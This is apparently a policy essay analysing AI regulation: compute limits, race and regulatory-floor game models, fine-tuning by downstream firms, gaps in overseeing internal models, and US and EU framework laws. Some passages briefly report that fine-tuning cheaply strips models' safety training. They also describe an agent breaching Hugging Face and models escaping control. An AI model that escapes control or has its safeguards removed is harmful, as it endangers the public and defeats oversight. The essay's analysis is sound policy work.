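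They compare a developer that always spends \$1,000 on training with a frontier developer that starts at the same amount and raises its spending about 3.6-fold every year. For both, hardware gets 1.4 times as efficient each year and algorithms 2.8 times. Their formula gives a gap in loss that widens to about 0.20 after a little over three years and then narrows. The gap is 0.09 after ten years, even though the frontier developer is then spending more than 300,000 times as much, and about 0.01 after twenty. With an older estimate of how compute affects loss, the gap takes about ten years to peak, so the convergence could be slow.

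A common compute limit would speed up this convergence. Once the frontier developer reached the limit, its raw training compute would stop growing, while a follower's could keep growing until it reached the limit too. Both would keep improving through better algorithms, so a fixed limit can make developers more equal without stopping their capabilities from rising.

To hold capability constant, a regulator would have to keep lowering the compute limit. The *International Agreement* estimates that the limit would have to fall by a factor of 3 each year if algorithmic progress continues at its historical pace. Its 16-chip allowance would then have to fall below a single H100 within three years, and eventually the rule would have to cover ordinary consumer computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The paper cites an estimate that the transformer alone reduced compute needs by a factor of about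 7, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

The convergence argument is most convincing for models that learn to imitate a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it holds when models learn from their own data or by trial and error, since such models may acquire abilities that the text doesn't contain. Among existing models, the best ones that are cheap to run have moved closer to the best overall on one benchmark, but Gundlach and colleagues consider the data on models that are cheap to train inconclusive, with some sign that the gap is constant or growing.

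### When the result depends on the measure

Fogelson and colleagues, three of whom wrote the earlier paper, found that whether developers converge depends on how one measures their performance. If the measure has an upper limit, such as 100 percent on a test, developers always converge in the long run, provided the one with less money keeps gaining effective compute. If it has no upper limit, they typically converge only if performance grows more slowly than $\log\log C$, where $C$ is compute. Two developers whose compute grows exponentially at different rates end up with a constant difference in $\log\log C$, so a gap remains on any measure that grows at least as fast as $\log\log C$.

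Two models can therefore look almost equal on one measure of an ability and far apart on another. If one model makes a mistake in 1 percent of steps and another in 0.1 percent, their success rates on a single step are 99 and 99.9 percent, which are almost the same. But if a single mistake ruins a task, the first model has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row, and the second has an even chance of completing 693. A customer who checks every step would see little difference between the models, but one who wants to leave the model alone for a day would see a large difference.

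For safety, the right measure depends on how the harm happens. Some dangers depend on whether a model is good enough at one task, such as guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. Once a model can do that, further improvement adds less danger. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that compute controls only delay such capabilities, because many developers will eventually reach the same level. A limit that binds only today's leaders would give regulators some time, but they would later have to deal with many more developers.

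Other dangers, such as the number of targets a model can attack or how quickly it adapts to defenders, keep growing with capability. With these dangers, a developer that is free to keep scaling can hold a lasting lead over one that isn't. A common limit on training removes the difference in training compute that sustains this lead, so it should reduce the leaders' advantage more for these dangers than for the first kind. Developers could still differ in inference compute and secret algorithms. Fogelson and colleagues assume that everyone benefits equally from algorithmic progress, but note that proprietary methods could slow the convergence considerably.

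### Resource limits and the number of firms

A limit on a developer's total compute also limits the compute it can use for safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could perform a wide range of tasks at least as well as people. Putting more resources into speed raises a firm's chance of finishing first, while putting more into safety lowers the risk of catastrophe if the firm succeeds but means it takes longer to build AGI.

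In the model, a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI only when the number of firms is below a critical number. Above that number, it expects AGI to do it more harm than good but races anyway, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would harm it even if it stayed out of the race. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives reverses at the critical number. With few firms, more resources can improve safety because developers can spend more on both safety and capability, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

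A common limit that lowers each firm's resources delays AGI, but its effect on the probability of catastrophe once AGI arrives depends on the number of firms. When there are fewer firms than the critical number, that probability falls as each firm's resources rise, so the limit makes catastrophe more likely. The limit makes catastrophe less likely when there are more firms than the critical number, because the probability then rises with resources.

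A higher $p$ doesn't necessarily mean more danger in the near future. Suppose AGI has an 80 percent chance of arriving within ten years and a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it does ($p$). The chance of a catastrophe within ten years is then 16 percent. If a limit cuts the chance of arrival to 50 percent and raises $p$ to 25 percent, the chance of a catastrophe in that period falls to 12.5 percent. But if AGI eventually arrives anyway and society doesn't use the extra time to make it safer, the limit has raised the eventual chance of a catastrophe.

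A regulator would therefore want to know whether the industry is above or below the critical number. That depends on how much firms expect to gain from AGI and lose from a catastrophe, which outsiders can't easily observe. If developers with less money do catch up with the leaders, more firms will be able to compete, which could move an industry from below the critical number to above it. A resource limit would then begin to reduce $p$, but the regulator would have more firms to monitor.

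Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result concerns a change in every firm's resources, so it can't be applied directly to a limit that cuts the leader's training compute by 90 percent and leaves the follower's unchanged. It also matters whether the limit applies to hardware or to training runs. A hardware limit reduces the total resources a developer can devote to speed and safety, as in the model. A limit on training runs restricts one way of using compute for speed but leaves the chips in place, so a developer can use them for safety research, or for experiments and inference that make up for the smaller run.

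## Rules that reach only part of the chain from model to user

A compute limit applies before a model exists, but many other safety rules apply only when a developer releases its model. Their effect depends on who controls the model afterwards.

### Who can add a safeguard after release

Suppose a rule forbids developers from releasing a model until it refuses requests for help obtaining chemical weapons. Every developer can comply the same way, by training its model to refuse.

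A developer that hosts its model can fix the model's refusals whenever users find a wording that gets past them, and the fix reaches every user at once.

A developer that releases a model's weights can't fix the copies people have already downloaded. It can publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch. Whoever runs a copy can add filters or train the model to stop refusing requests. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites experiments, some of them on Meta's Llama 2, in which researchers cheaply removed a model's safety training and kept most of its abilities. Those experiments used older models, and developers are working on more durable safeguards. But a test on the day of release still checks safeguards that the next user may be able to change.

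When a firm adapts another developer's hosted model, the two companies divide control. The original developer can monitor what the adapting firm trains the model on and cut off that firm's access. The adapting firm can add filters to its own product but has only limited means of fixing the underlying model.

If a company uses its model only internally, the rule never applies, and the company can add safeguards at any time or leave them out. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that frontier companies often do research with "helpful-only" versions of their models, which comply with any request.

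| How the developer deploys its model | Who can add a safeguard later | Who cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts it | The developer, for all users at once | Users, apart from their own precautions |
| Releases weights | Whoever runs a copy | The developer, for copies already downloaded |
| Lets other firms adapt a hosted model | The developer, and the adapting firm for its own product | The adapting firm, for most flaws inside the model |
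| Uses it internally | The developer | Anyone outside the company |

Other uniform rules affect developers even more unequally. A company that hosts its own model can easily meet a requirement to be able to withdraw it if it proves dangerous, but the same requirement effectively bans releasing weights, because downloaded copies can't be recalled.

### Firms that modify other developers' models

Williams and colleagues call anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies another developer's model a "downstream developer". There are probably thousands of these developers. Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models at the time of the paper, many of them apparently modified versions of others. The number of organisations on Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023.

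These firms can weaken a model's safeguards deliberately or by accident. In one experiment, researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make GPT-4 act on harmful instructions, and their training data passed the company's checks. In another, fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened a model's safeguards. A firm that fine-tunes a model to build a legal chatbot could therefore unknowingly weaken its refusal to help with chemical weapons.

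Downstream developers can also make a model more capable. Williams and colleagues report a comparison of techniques such as teaching a model to use a web browser or having it choose among several draft answers. Most raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many raised them more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. So a model trained just below a compute threshold could perform like one well above it on some tasks, even though its original developer had complied in full.

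A regulator could make the original developer responsible for these risks. The developer could monitor fine-tuning, check who its customers are, or refuse modifications that use more than, say, 10 percent of the original training compute. It could also leave a margin in its safety assessment for changes that others are likely to make. A developer that releases its model's weights loses most of these options. It can still test how easily others could make the model dangerous, leave a larger margin, and write prohibitions into the licence, though a malicious user will ignore them.

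If the duty falls on the modifying firm instead, that firm may be unable to carry it out. A firm that holds the weights can examine and repair the model, but one that works through a hosted service may lack the access or information to find out what its changes have broken. Many modifying firms are also small, and there are too many of them to supervise closely. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend placing duties on original developers first, then adding targeted duties for modifying firms that can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. They found surprisingly few verified cases of a modified model causing harm, although it is hard to prove that the modification was the cause.

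### How a weak floor can reduce safety

A rule for one firm also changes the other firm's incentives. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) models a general developer that builds an AI model and a specialist that adapts it, for example for hospitals. The regulator first announces minimum safety levels. The general developer then invests in safety and performance, and the specialist adds to both. Customers pay more for a safer or better-performing product, and the two firms split the revenue in agreed shares.

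In an earlier version, also called *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) worked out a simpler game with safety alone. Let $a$ be the safety the general developer provides and $b$ what the specialist adds, so the product's final safety is $a+b$. In their example, revenue equals final safety and each firm's cost is the square of its own contribution. If the general developer gets a share $q$ of the revenue, the payoffs are

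$$U_{\text{general}} = q(a+b) - a^2, \qquad U_{\text{specialist}} = (1-q)(a+b) - b^2.$$

Without a rule, the specialist does best by adding $b = (1-q)/2$, whatever the general developer has done. The general developer knows this and chooses $a = q/2$. With equal shares, each contributes 0.25, final safety is 0.50 and each firm earns 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.49. The product already meets this floor, at 0.50, but the floor changes what happens if the general developer stops doing safety work. Without the floor, the specialist would still add only 0.25, and the general developer would lose 0.125 in revenue to save 0.0625 in costs. With the floor, the specialist has to make up the difference or give up the product. It complies, because complying costs 0.240 and brings in 0.245. By stopping, the general developer now loses only 0.005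 in revenue and still saves 0.0625 in costs.

It therefore cuts its safety work from 0.25 to zero. The specialist raises its own from 0.25 to 0.49, so final safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

The fall in safety can be larger. With equal shares, the general developer earns half the floor if it does nothing and 0.1875 otherwise, so it prefers to do nothing whenever the floor is above 0.375. A floor of 0.38 reduces final safety by almost a quarter. A floor below 0.375 has no effect, and one of 0.50 or above can't reduce safety, because the specialist must then reach at least the level of safety reached without a floor.

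The firms might renegotiate their shares once they know the rule. Laufer and colleagues work through this for the floor of 0.49, assuming that the firms choose the split with the highest combined payoff. The general developer's share rises from 50 to about 88 percent, which gives it all the profit. It no longer stops its safety work, but each firm contributes 0.245, so final safety again falls to 0.49.

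A general developer with a larger share of the revenue has more to gain from a weak floor. If it gets 20 percent and the shares are fixed, only floors between 0.45 and 0.50 reduce safety. If it gets 80 percent, the range starts at about 0.30. A floor that is harmless where specialists have strong bargaining positions could therefore reduce safety where they depend on one dominant supplier.

### Floors on both firms

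The two firms do less safety work than would benefit them both, because each pays the full cost of its contribution but gets only half the revenue. If each contributed 0.5, final safety would be 1 and each would earn 0.25 instead of 0.1875.

The general developer and the specialist can't reach this result by agreement alone. Once the general developer has contributed 0.5, the specialist can earn 0.3125 by adding only 0.25. That leaves the general developer with 0.125, less than if it had contributed 0.25 in the first place. The general developer foresees this, so it contributes less than 0.5.

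A safety floor of 0.5 for the general developer and 1 for the finished product prevents either firm from leaving the work to the other. Both firms then earn a third more than they would without a rule, and final safety doubles. Laufer and colleagues describe such a rule as a commitment device that both firms would be willing to pay for.

The table compares the rules when revenue is split equally. The cases with no rule and with both floors come from Laufer and colleagues, and the others follow from their formulas.

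| Safety floor | General developer's work | Specialist's work | Final safety | General developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.38 for the specialist | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the general developer | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
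| 0.5 for the general developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A high floor for the specialist alone reaches the same final safety as the two floors together. But the general developer then does just enough to keep the specialist from giving up, and takes all the profit, so it would prefer this rule to any other in the table. When a large developer says regulators should focus on how other firms use its models, its profits may be part of the reason. A floor for the general developer alone never lowers safety in this model, but it puts the whole extra cost on that firm.

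The 2026 version includes performance again. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with these quadratic costs, some weak floor on the specialist reduces safety whenever doing safety and performance work together isn't too much more expensive than doing them separately. Their proof that floors on both firms can benefit both also requires that the two kinds of work not make each other much cheaper, because if they do, the market may already reward enough of both. They also simulated almost 50,000 combinations of floors and revenue shares, and tried three ways for the firms to bargain. Under all three, weak floors still reduced safety, but only modestly and in a narrow range, while floors in a wider range benefited both firms. A regulator could avoid the backfiring effect by setting the floor for the finished product no lower than the level the market already provides. Adding a floor for the general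 developer isn't enough by itself, because that firm can still cut its safety work if its floor is low.

### What the result assumes

In the model, a unit of safety is worth the same whichever firm provides it. Real safeguards are often less interchangeable. A hospital software company can filter its chatbot's answers but may be unable to remove dangerous knowledge from the underlying AI model. If the general developer cuts safety work that only it can do, a specialist could meet the safety floor and still sell a more dangerous product than the economic model predicts.

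Laufer and colleagues also assume that the specialist can only add safety, but in a June 2025 version of their paper they acknowledge that fine-tuning can undo earlier safety work, especially when weights are open. When that happens, a safety floor for the general developer protects less than it appears to, which strengthens the case for checking the finished product too.

In the economic model, customers pay for safety. A hospital might plausibly pay for accurate medical notes, but customers are less likely to pay for protection against chemical weapons, which mostly benefits other people. Laufer and colleagues point out that a weak floor can't reduce safety if the market would provide none anyway. Backfiring is therefore mainly a concern for the kinds of safety that customers already demand.

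A developer that gives its weights away fits the model poorly for a similar reason. If it gets no share of the specialist's revenue, it has no commercial reason in this model to do any safety work, so a floor on the specialist can't make it do less. A floor on the developer would leave it with costs and no revenue, so in the model it would stop supplying the specialist.

The analysis also assumes only one general developer. With several, specialists could choose a supplier that had done more of the safety work, and Laufer and colleagues think this competition could weaken the effect. They compare the problem to Amazon's use of outside delivery companies. Investigators documented fatal crashes involving these companies and Amazon policies that put them under pressure, but Amazon maintains that the contractors are responsible. Some labour regulators have responded to similar arrangements by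 advocating "joint employment", which makes both companies responsible for workers. The comparison makes the incentive plausible, but nobody has yet measured the effect among AI developers.

### Three gaps in the oversight of internal use

A rule can also miss a model because its developer never provides it to another firm or customer. A company may let such a model read its private code, launch training runs or direct other AI systems, permissions it would not give a customer's chatbot. Kwon and Casper examined how the EU's AI Act and its code of practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act treated such models as of January 2026, and found three gaps.

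One problem is that the rules don't make clear which internal uses of a model they cover. The EU act covers a system that a company puts into service "for own use", which probably includes internal deployment, but it exempts systems built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper argue that this exemption should not cover AI that helps to build commercial models, though the boundary is untested. California and New York require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither state defines "extensively".

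Timing is another problem. A released product usually comes in versions, and a regulator can ask for an assessment of each. An internal model, however, may change every day as its developer trains it on company code, connects it to new tools or makes specialised copies. The two states require quarterly summaries of internal risks, and the EU code requires a new assessment when capabilities change materially. But under all three regimes, the company largely decides which changes are important enough to report or reassess. It could judge each small change harmless and never assess their combined effect.

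The third gap is that regulators lack information about internal models. Customers, researchers and journalists notice when a released model misbehaves, but they don't see what an internal model does. California and New York receive the company's summaries, not the underlying test results. New York also makes large developers register, so the state knows who they are but not which models they use internally. In the EU, companies must submit their most detailed reports when they place a model on the market, so for a purely internal model regulators would mainly see a general description of the company's safety procedures. They can demand more, but they first have to know what to ask for.

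### Whether rules on release push risk into internal use

Kwon and Casper warn that if rules concentrate on release, companies may keep their most capable systems internal, where oversight is weakest. They argue this from incentives and don't measure the effect. A bill in the US Senate, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would create this incentive. It forbids developers to deploy a model without complying, but defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company.

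But withholding a model doesn't necessarily increase the total risk, because it also prevents outsiders from misusing it. The following percentages are invented to show which factors matter. They give the chance of a serious accident from a model that the company would use internally in any case, and the total risk is the sum of the two columns.

| What the developer does | Risk from outside use | Risk from internal use | Total |
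|---|---|---|---|
| Releases the model without a rule | 3% | 1% | 4% |
| Complies with a rule on release | 1% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Keeps the model internal | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Keeps it internal and uses it more intensively | 0% | 2% | 2% |

Compliance halves the internal risk in this example because some of the required repairs also protect the company's own staff and systems. A company that withholds the model loses that benefit, but the total risk is still lower than if it had complied and released. The total is higher than under compliance only if the company also uses the model more intensively, for instance by using the computers that would have served customers for AI research. The labs in Gan's racing model did something similar when a safety floor led them to stop serving customers. Even then, internal risk would have to more than quadruple before the rule was worse than having no rule.

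A release rule probably shifts some risk inside companies, in that a larger share of the remaining risk arises there. Whether total risk increases depends on what a company does with the model it withholds. The risk from a withheld model is greatest when the developer can use it to speed up its own research and has enough money to do without the revenue from releasing it. A company that depends on sales has a strong reason to comply and release. It may still use the model internally while it completes the required checks, so slower approval could lengthen the period in which only its own staff can see what the model does.

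The events of 2026 don't show whether release rules lead companies to hold models back. The agent that breached Hugging Face ran on an unreleased OpenAI model, which shows that internal use can harm outsiders. But OpenAI was evaluating the model, and would have had to do so internally under almost any rule. Anthropic restricted Mythos because of the model's abilities and not, as far as is known, to avoid a release rule. To test whether rules have this effect, researchers would need the dates when each company first used a model internally and when it released it, from before and after a rule took effect. Regulators don't routinely collect those dates.

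A regulator could remove the advantage of withholding a model by applying the same duties to internal use. Kwon and Casper suggest basing these duties on what the model does, for example whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive systems. This test is closely tied to the danger, but the regulator would have to rely on the company's own account of how it uses the model. A limit on how much computing a model may use before its developer must comply would be easier to check, though a model can use a lot of computing harmlessly or cause serious harm with very little. Either rule would have to allow experiments that show whether a model is dangerous, and a company could present ordinary use as an experiment.

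## Substitute safeguards in current laws and company policies

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that makes large AI developers write, publish and follow a safety framework. California's law is in force, and the other two begin to apply in January 2027. Each developer describes in its framework how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risk, so it largely decides how strict its own legal duty will be.

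### Whom the rules cover and what they fix

California's SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than \$500 million in revenue the previous year.

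A large developer must cover ten topics in its framework, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages risks from internal use. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than \$1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or evading control. The developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and chooses its own safeguards.

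The table compares California's law with the other main rules.

| Rule | Whom it covers | What it fixes | What the developer chooses | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above $10^{25}$ FLOP or by designation | Duties to assess and reduce systemic risk, protect models and report serious incidents | Risk tiers, safeguards, and whether to sign the code | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
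| California SB 53 | Developers above $10^{26}$ operations, with most duties only above \$500 million in revenue | A published framework that the developer must follow, and incident reports within 15 days | Capability thresholds, safeguards and their strength | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same thresholds as California | A detailed framework, incident reports within 72 hours, and registration | The same as in California | From January 2027 |
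| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | A framework, a yearly independent audit, and incident reports within 72 hours | Thresholds, safeguards and the auditor | Disclosure and incident reporting from January 2027, framework and audit from January 2028 |
| White House Accord | The six companies that signed it | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | The controls, the auditor and the tests | Since September 2026, voluntarily |

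New York's amended act, as published by the New York State Legislature, covers the same ten topics as SB 53 but requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle them. A new state office can write rules to implement the act and can require more reporting, but the act doesn't direct the office to set a minimum strength for any safeguard.

Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers' compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). An audit makes it harder for a company to ignore its own framework, but a company could still pass by following a weak one. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* that the three states have effectively created a national standard, because developers will offer their models in those states as well as everywhere else.

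The EU act has the widest scope. Its compute threshold is a tenth of the American one, and the European Commission can designate smaller models. According to CSIS, it also covers societal risks such as large-scale manipulation, which the state laws leave out. Developers can show compliance by signing the Code of Practice. The code, as quoted by METR, requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. Signatories also commit to go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable, but they set the criteria for that themselves.

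The accord likewise lets each company set its own level of safety. Auditors assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), but each company decides what its controls are intended to do. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they may later agree on a common level of safety.

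Several stricter provisions never became law. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, and none of the newer state bills that CSIS compares includes that duty. CSIS also reports that legislators in California and New York removed mandatory outside evaluations before their laws were final. New York also lowered its fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The remaining provisions mostly match what leading companies were already doing, so the laws probably don't require many of them to do more.

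### Federal rules and pre-emption

The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law at the start of December 2026 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). After Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, the White House considered requiring the government to review the most capable models before release. The order it issued in June set up only a voluntary process, according to CSIS. The December deadline for hiring auditors is more specific, but it doesn't set a level of safety that companies' models must meet.

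No federal statute overrides the state laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that attempts to override them have so far come only from executive action.

The FRONTIER Act, the leading bill in Congress, covers developers of models above $10^{26}$ operations. In its original form, it would stop states from adding "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, proposed on November 19 that it override only weaker state laws. The full revised text was not public ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

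The original version would give developers one set of duties across the country. The revised version would set a national minimum that states could exceed. Since developers usually offer a model nationwide, the strictest state could then set the standard for everyone. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told Keith's panel that companies need a consistent standard in all 50 states. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, objected to a provision that would override state laws for three years, which he considers far too long for AI.

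Congress may not settle this soon. Democrats won both chambers in November, but states may move faster, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### The same duty at different levels

SB 53 sets no minimum strength for safeguards. Suppose two developers have equally capable models that could help someone make a biological weapon. One commits in its framework to block requests for this help with filters, and to have outside experts try to defeat the filters before release. The other commits to prohibit this use of its model in its terms of service and to investigate complaints. Both could comply with the law.

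The company policies that METR compared in December 2025 used different baselines to judge a model's risk. OpenAI treated a model's biological capability as high if it gave novices meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. Amazon compared its models with other publicly available research and existing tools. Meta's critical threshold applied only if a catastrophe would not happen without "this particular model". If a new model could guide a novice through making a known pathogen, and a rival's freely available model could already do so almost as well, the new model would cross OpenAI's threshold but might not cross Amazon's or Meta's.

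A framework law also allows both risk compensation and substitute safeguards if the developer has worded its framework broadly enough. The developer can rewrite the framework too. In California, it must publish any material change with a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need approval.

The penalties may encourage vague commitments, because the more a developer promises, the more liability it risks. A large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to \$1 million per violation in California, and up to \$3 million for repeat violations in New York. California's maximum is only 0.2 percent of the lowest annual revenue that makes a developer "large". New York's requirement of detail discourages vagueness, but a company can still describe a weak safeguard in detail.

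The duty still has some effect. A company that has promised a safeguard can't quietly drop it, and California also prohibits misleading statements about compliance. The law can also require a developer to consider certain dangers. Meta's policy covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, while California's definition of catastrophic risk also includes a model evading control. Formally, Meta would have had to consider that danger too, but it could still decide how much protection was enough.

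### Specific rules and broad principles

A regulator could instead write the safeguards into the law. *From Principles to Rules* compares high-level principles, such as a duty to make AI systems safe and secure, with specific rules, such as a duty to test for dangerous capabilities by a prescribed method. Specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier and cheaper to enforce, but they can become outdated and lead to box-ticking. Broad principles adapt more easily and suit a regulator who doesn't know which behaviour would best reduce the risk.

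Differences between developers strengthen the case for principles. For example, a rule might require an automated filter on every answer. A company with millions of anonymous users might gain a lot from the filter. One that serves 50 vetted research institutes might get more protection for the same money by checking its customers, but those checks would not count toward compliance. If a developer released its model's weights, users could remove the filter.

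A rule that states only a principle also lets a company choose a cheaper safeguard that protects less. The regulator then has to judge whether, for example, checking customers protects as well as filtering answers, and the company usually knows more about this. So the benefit of letting developers substitute safeguards depends on how well the regulator can compare them.

*From Principles to Rules* recommends that regulators start with principles, closely oversee compliance, and urgently build up their own expertise. The requirements would probably become more specific over time. This advice assumes that the risks are poorly understood, that many safety practices are still new, and that developers are best placed to improve them.

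The state laws follow the first part of this advice much more closely than the second. California's emergency services office receives incident reports and summaries of internal risks, and the attorney general can sue a developer that violates its framework. But the law doesn't require any agency to decide whether a framework is strict enough. Illinois's auditors will add scrutiny, but they won't settle that question either unless the state also tells them what an adequate safeguard is.

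A law can set specific rules for some duties and leave the method open for others. A 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents works as a specific rule because it places little burden on each company and doesn't displace other safeguards. The best way to prevent misuse varies much more between developers, so prescribing a method for that duty is more likely to do harm.

### Safeguards that depend on competitors

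A company that writes its own framework can make its safeguards depend on what other developers do. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) found explicit or implied references to competitors' risk in the policies of at least six companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

OpenAI's version of this clause is among the most detailed. If another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic included a similar clause and committed to pressing the US government for regulation if it used the clause.

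The argument for such clauses is that when attackers can use a rival's unprotected model, a company that blocks them on its own model spends money without preventing harm. This is reasonable, but it assumes that blocked attackers will switch to the rival's model.

Suppose three equally capable models block 99, 95 and 80 percent of dangerous requests. The first two companies invoke their clauses and lower their safeguards to 81 percent, just above the weakest model. If every attacker already used the weakest model, 20 percent of dangerous requests would succeed both before and after the change. If attackers were spread evenly over the three models, the success rate would rise from about 9 to 19 percent. This hypothetical example shows how one developer's weak safeguards can lead others to weaken theirs, even though each keeps its promise to stay above the weakest model.

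Williams and colleagues argue that misuse risk would stay the same only if attackers knew about the riskier model, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing from using two models together. The first two conditions are questionable, because attackers may prefer a well-known model or find an open one hard to run. Williams and colleagues consider the third unlikely, because attackers can do more harm by combining models with different strengths.

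The argument is even weaker for accidents. If one AI model has a 1 percent chance of escaping control, a second, independent one with the same chance raises the chance that at least one escapes to almost 2 percent. The second company adds its risk whatever the first company does. In Gan's model of an AI race, one lab's restraint also lowered the total risk, mostly by removing that lab's own share.

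A company also has to establish that its rival's safeguards are weaker. Rivals don't publish everything they do, and companies struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. A company under competitive pressure may overestimate a rival's capability or underestimate the rival's safeguards, and either mistake would give the company a reason to lower its own safeguards.

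Williams and colleagues point out that small reductions in safeguards can also add up. Each company may correctly judge that its own change adds little risk, then treat the new, higher risk as the baseline for its next decision. They add that it is unusual to relax safeguards because of what a competitor has done. An airline, for example, could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor's planes had killed more people.

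Framework laws don't clearly prohibit these clauses. If a company's framework includes one, the company still follows its framework when it lowers its safeguards under the clause. It might not even have to publish a change, since the text of the framework stays the same. California does stop developers from disregarding the risk from information when the only other source is another AI model, although they may disregard it if the information is publicly available elsewhere. A rival's model may still affect which safeguards a developer chooses.

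According to Williams and colleagues, the EU code appears to allow comparisons with open models for security (protection against theft), but its position on other safeguards is less clear. The distinction makes some sense because a thief gains little by stealing a developer's model if anyone can download an equally capable one, but the open model's availability doesn't reduce the chance that the developer's own model causes an accident.

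A law that set a minimum level of protection for every developer it covered would stop those developers from going below it. They could still justify dropping any protection above the minimum by pointing to a competitor the law didn't cover.

### Anthropic's condition of a significant lead

In February 2026, Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that could pose a catastrophic risk. It would delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", as quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. The clause on competitors in its earlier policy applied only if a rival had weaker safeguards. Under the new policy, a rival's capability alone could release Anthropic from its commitment to delay, even if the rival had strong safeguards.

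At most one developer can have a significant lead over all the others, so this clause would bind at most one company at a time, even if every company adopted it. It would bind none when the top two companies were close, which is also when competitive pressure is likely to be strongest.

The clause resembles half of the pacing that Fudenberg and Koh describe. It covers the leader's wait but includes no commitment to keep to a safe speed once a rival has caught up, so on its own it would let the race start again.

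Anthropic's defence is easy to understand if a lead is time for safety work, as in Gan's analysis. Once the leader has used up that time, further delay could let a rival go first, which could make the outcome worse if the rival is less careful. But every developer has an interest in believing that it is more careful than its rivals. The condition also depends on what Anthropic believes about its lead, which it can't measure reliably because companies keep their strongest models internal for a time.

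Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the companies had themselves to blame for the race because they had resisted turning their voluntary commitments into law. His criticism concerns the industry's past conduct and doesn't show that Anthropic could now slow the race alone. But it suggests a way to test a developer that says it would be stricter if it didn't fear losing its lead. If the developer means this, it should support a rule that binds its rivals too.

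The clause sets only a minimum, so Anthropic can delay for longer than it promised. Its decision to postpone pretraining in late 2026 may be an example, depending on how large Anthropic believed its lead was.

### Restricted access to dangerous capabilities

Companies also use substitute safeguards to offset greater capability, as well as to justify weaker protection. In September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "critical" level for cybersecurity. The general-release version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI limited the full cyber functions to a small group of testers.

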